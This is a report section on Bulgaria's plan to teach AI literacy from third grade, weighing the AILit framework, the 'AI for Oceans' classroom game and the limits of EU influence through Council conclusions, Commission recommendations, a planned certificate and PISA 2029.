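Bulgaria's publicly known aims match the framework in spirit, but they are so broad that almost any framework would fit them. A real comparison needs the expected results for each stage. The ministry could have used the framework when it wrote those results, because a draft had been public since May 2025 (Rowe, 2026, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*). Slovakia's aims are much easier to compare, and they match well, including the parts on data, sources and healthy limits.

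Pupils have to use very little AI in this framework, which makes it especially interesting for third grade. Only one of the 19 basic activities clearly requires them to operate a generative tool. They make a picture on a theme such as winter and explain how their prompt shaped it. In a few others, they look at AI output that the teacher could print or show on a screen. Most activities need no AI. In one, a pupil plays a robot that sorts pictures of rubbish by fixed rules, and the class sees what happens when a new picture doesn't fit the rules. A Bulgarian teacher could already use this activity in computer modelling lessons.

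The official example for primary schools is an online game called "AI for Oceans", which takes an hour and is suitable from age seven, according to the AILit Framework's *What is an AI Literacy Exemplar?* Children label pictures as fish or not fish, and the program learns from their labels to sort new pictures. If the children have shown it only ordinary fish, it may get a crab or an odd-looking fish wrong. They can see that the mistake came from their own examples, which introduces bias better than a definition does. Teachers can also do the labelling offline with printed pictures.

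The framework has two weaknesses for Bulgaria. The first is that it doesn't attach ages or grades to its levels, so "basic" could mean third grade or seventh. Some basic activities are clearly too hard for most nine-year-olds, such as reading a model card, a technical summary of how an AI system works and its limits. The second is that CodeAI, the American non-profit formerly called Code.org, supported the work on the framework and also made the game. The game is a good choice, but someone other than CodeAI should test whether children remember the lesson a month later.

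### What the EU can ask of Bulgaria

Under the EU treaties, each member state decides what its schools teach, so the EU cannot require Bulgaria to teach AI in third grade or forbid it to. The EU may fund projects, collect evidence and make recommendations, but it may not harmonise national school laws. Data protection law and the AI Act do give it binding power over the AI tools that schools use, such as software that marks pupils' essays.

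On 11 May 2026 the education ministers of the member states approved conclusions on teachers in the age of AI. They invited governments to include AI literacy in teachers' initial training and later courses, to involve teachers in designing AI projects, and to consider how AI affects their workload. They also supported using AI tools where they add educational value and suit pupils' age.

The ministers set no starting age, and both sides of the Bulgarian argument could quote them. They wrote that AI can help tailor teaching to individual pupils and show early on what a child has missed. They also warned that excessive and aimless use of screens and AI may confuse young pupils, and sometimes make it harder for them to concentrate and gain skills. Bulgaria would face no penalty for ignoring this advice, but the part on training would be the most useful to follow, because the country's own training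 plans are vague.

The European Commission made further proposals on 5 November in an education package that includes two proposed Council recommendations, one on basic skills and one on the teaching profession. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils sweeping reforms as student skills and teacher numbers decline* (2026) explains that such recommendations are non-binding and need the member states' approval. Neither had been approved when Xinhua's *EU unveils education package to tackle declining skills, teacher shortages* (2026) appeared. The Bulgarian newspaper Duma wrongly called the proposals "legislative changes". A document from the Austrian Parliament lists the planned package among the Commission's non-legislative initiatives.

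The Commission will write age-appropriate learning outcomes for AI literacy, based on the June framework, and guidance on assessing them, according to EUbusiness' *EU education and skills package to tackle declining basic skills* (2026). This smaller proposal is the most useful one for Bulgaria's plan because it would fill the framework's main gap and help with the Bulgarian ombudsman's concern about assessment. EUbusiness gives no publication date for the outcomes, but Bulgaria's syllabus writers could still use them if they come out during 2027.

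The Commission also wants a European consortium to provide trusted AI services for schools, which could save Bulgaria some of the work of checking tools. A "Healthy Screens Pledge" would give schools and parents shared guidance on screen time.

The European Commission plans to pilot an AI literacy certificate from 2027/28. The certificate is for 15-year-olds, according to Euronews' *EU plans to deliver 'AI literacy' certificates to students* (2026), so it gives little guidance on when lessons should begin. A Bulgarian child now in third grade will turn 15 in about 2032. Commission vice-president Roxana Mînzatu said the certificate would help pupils understand AI, check its answers and "know when to switch off", according to Naharnet's *EU plans 'AI literacy' certificates for schoolchildren* (2026).

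An international comparison will come sooner, when PISA 2029 includes a test of media and AI literacy, again for 15-year-olds. The Bulgarian pupils who will take it are mostly in seventh grade now. If the new syllabuses start in September 2028, these pupils will have had less than a year of the lessons, so their scores will be a useful baseline but won't show whether the plan works.
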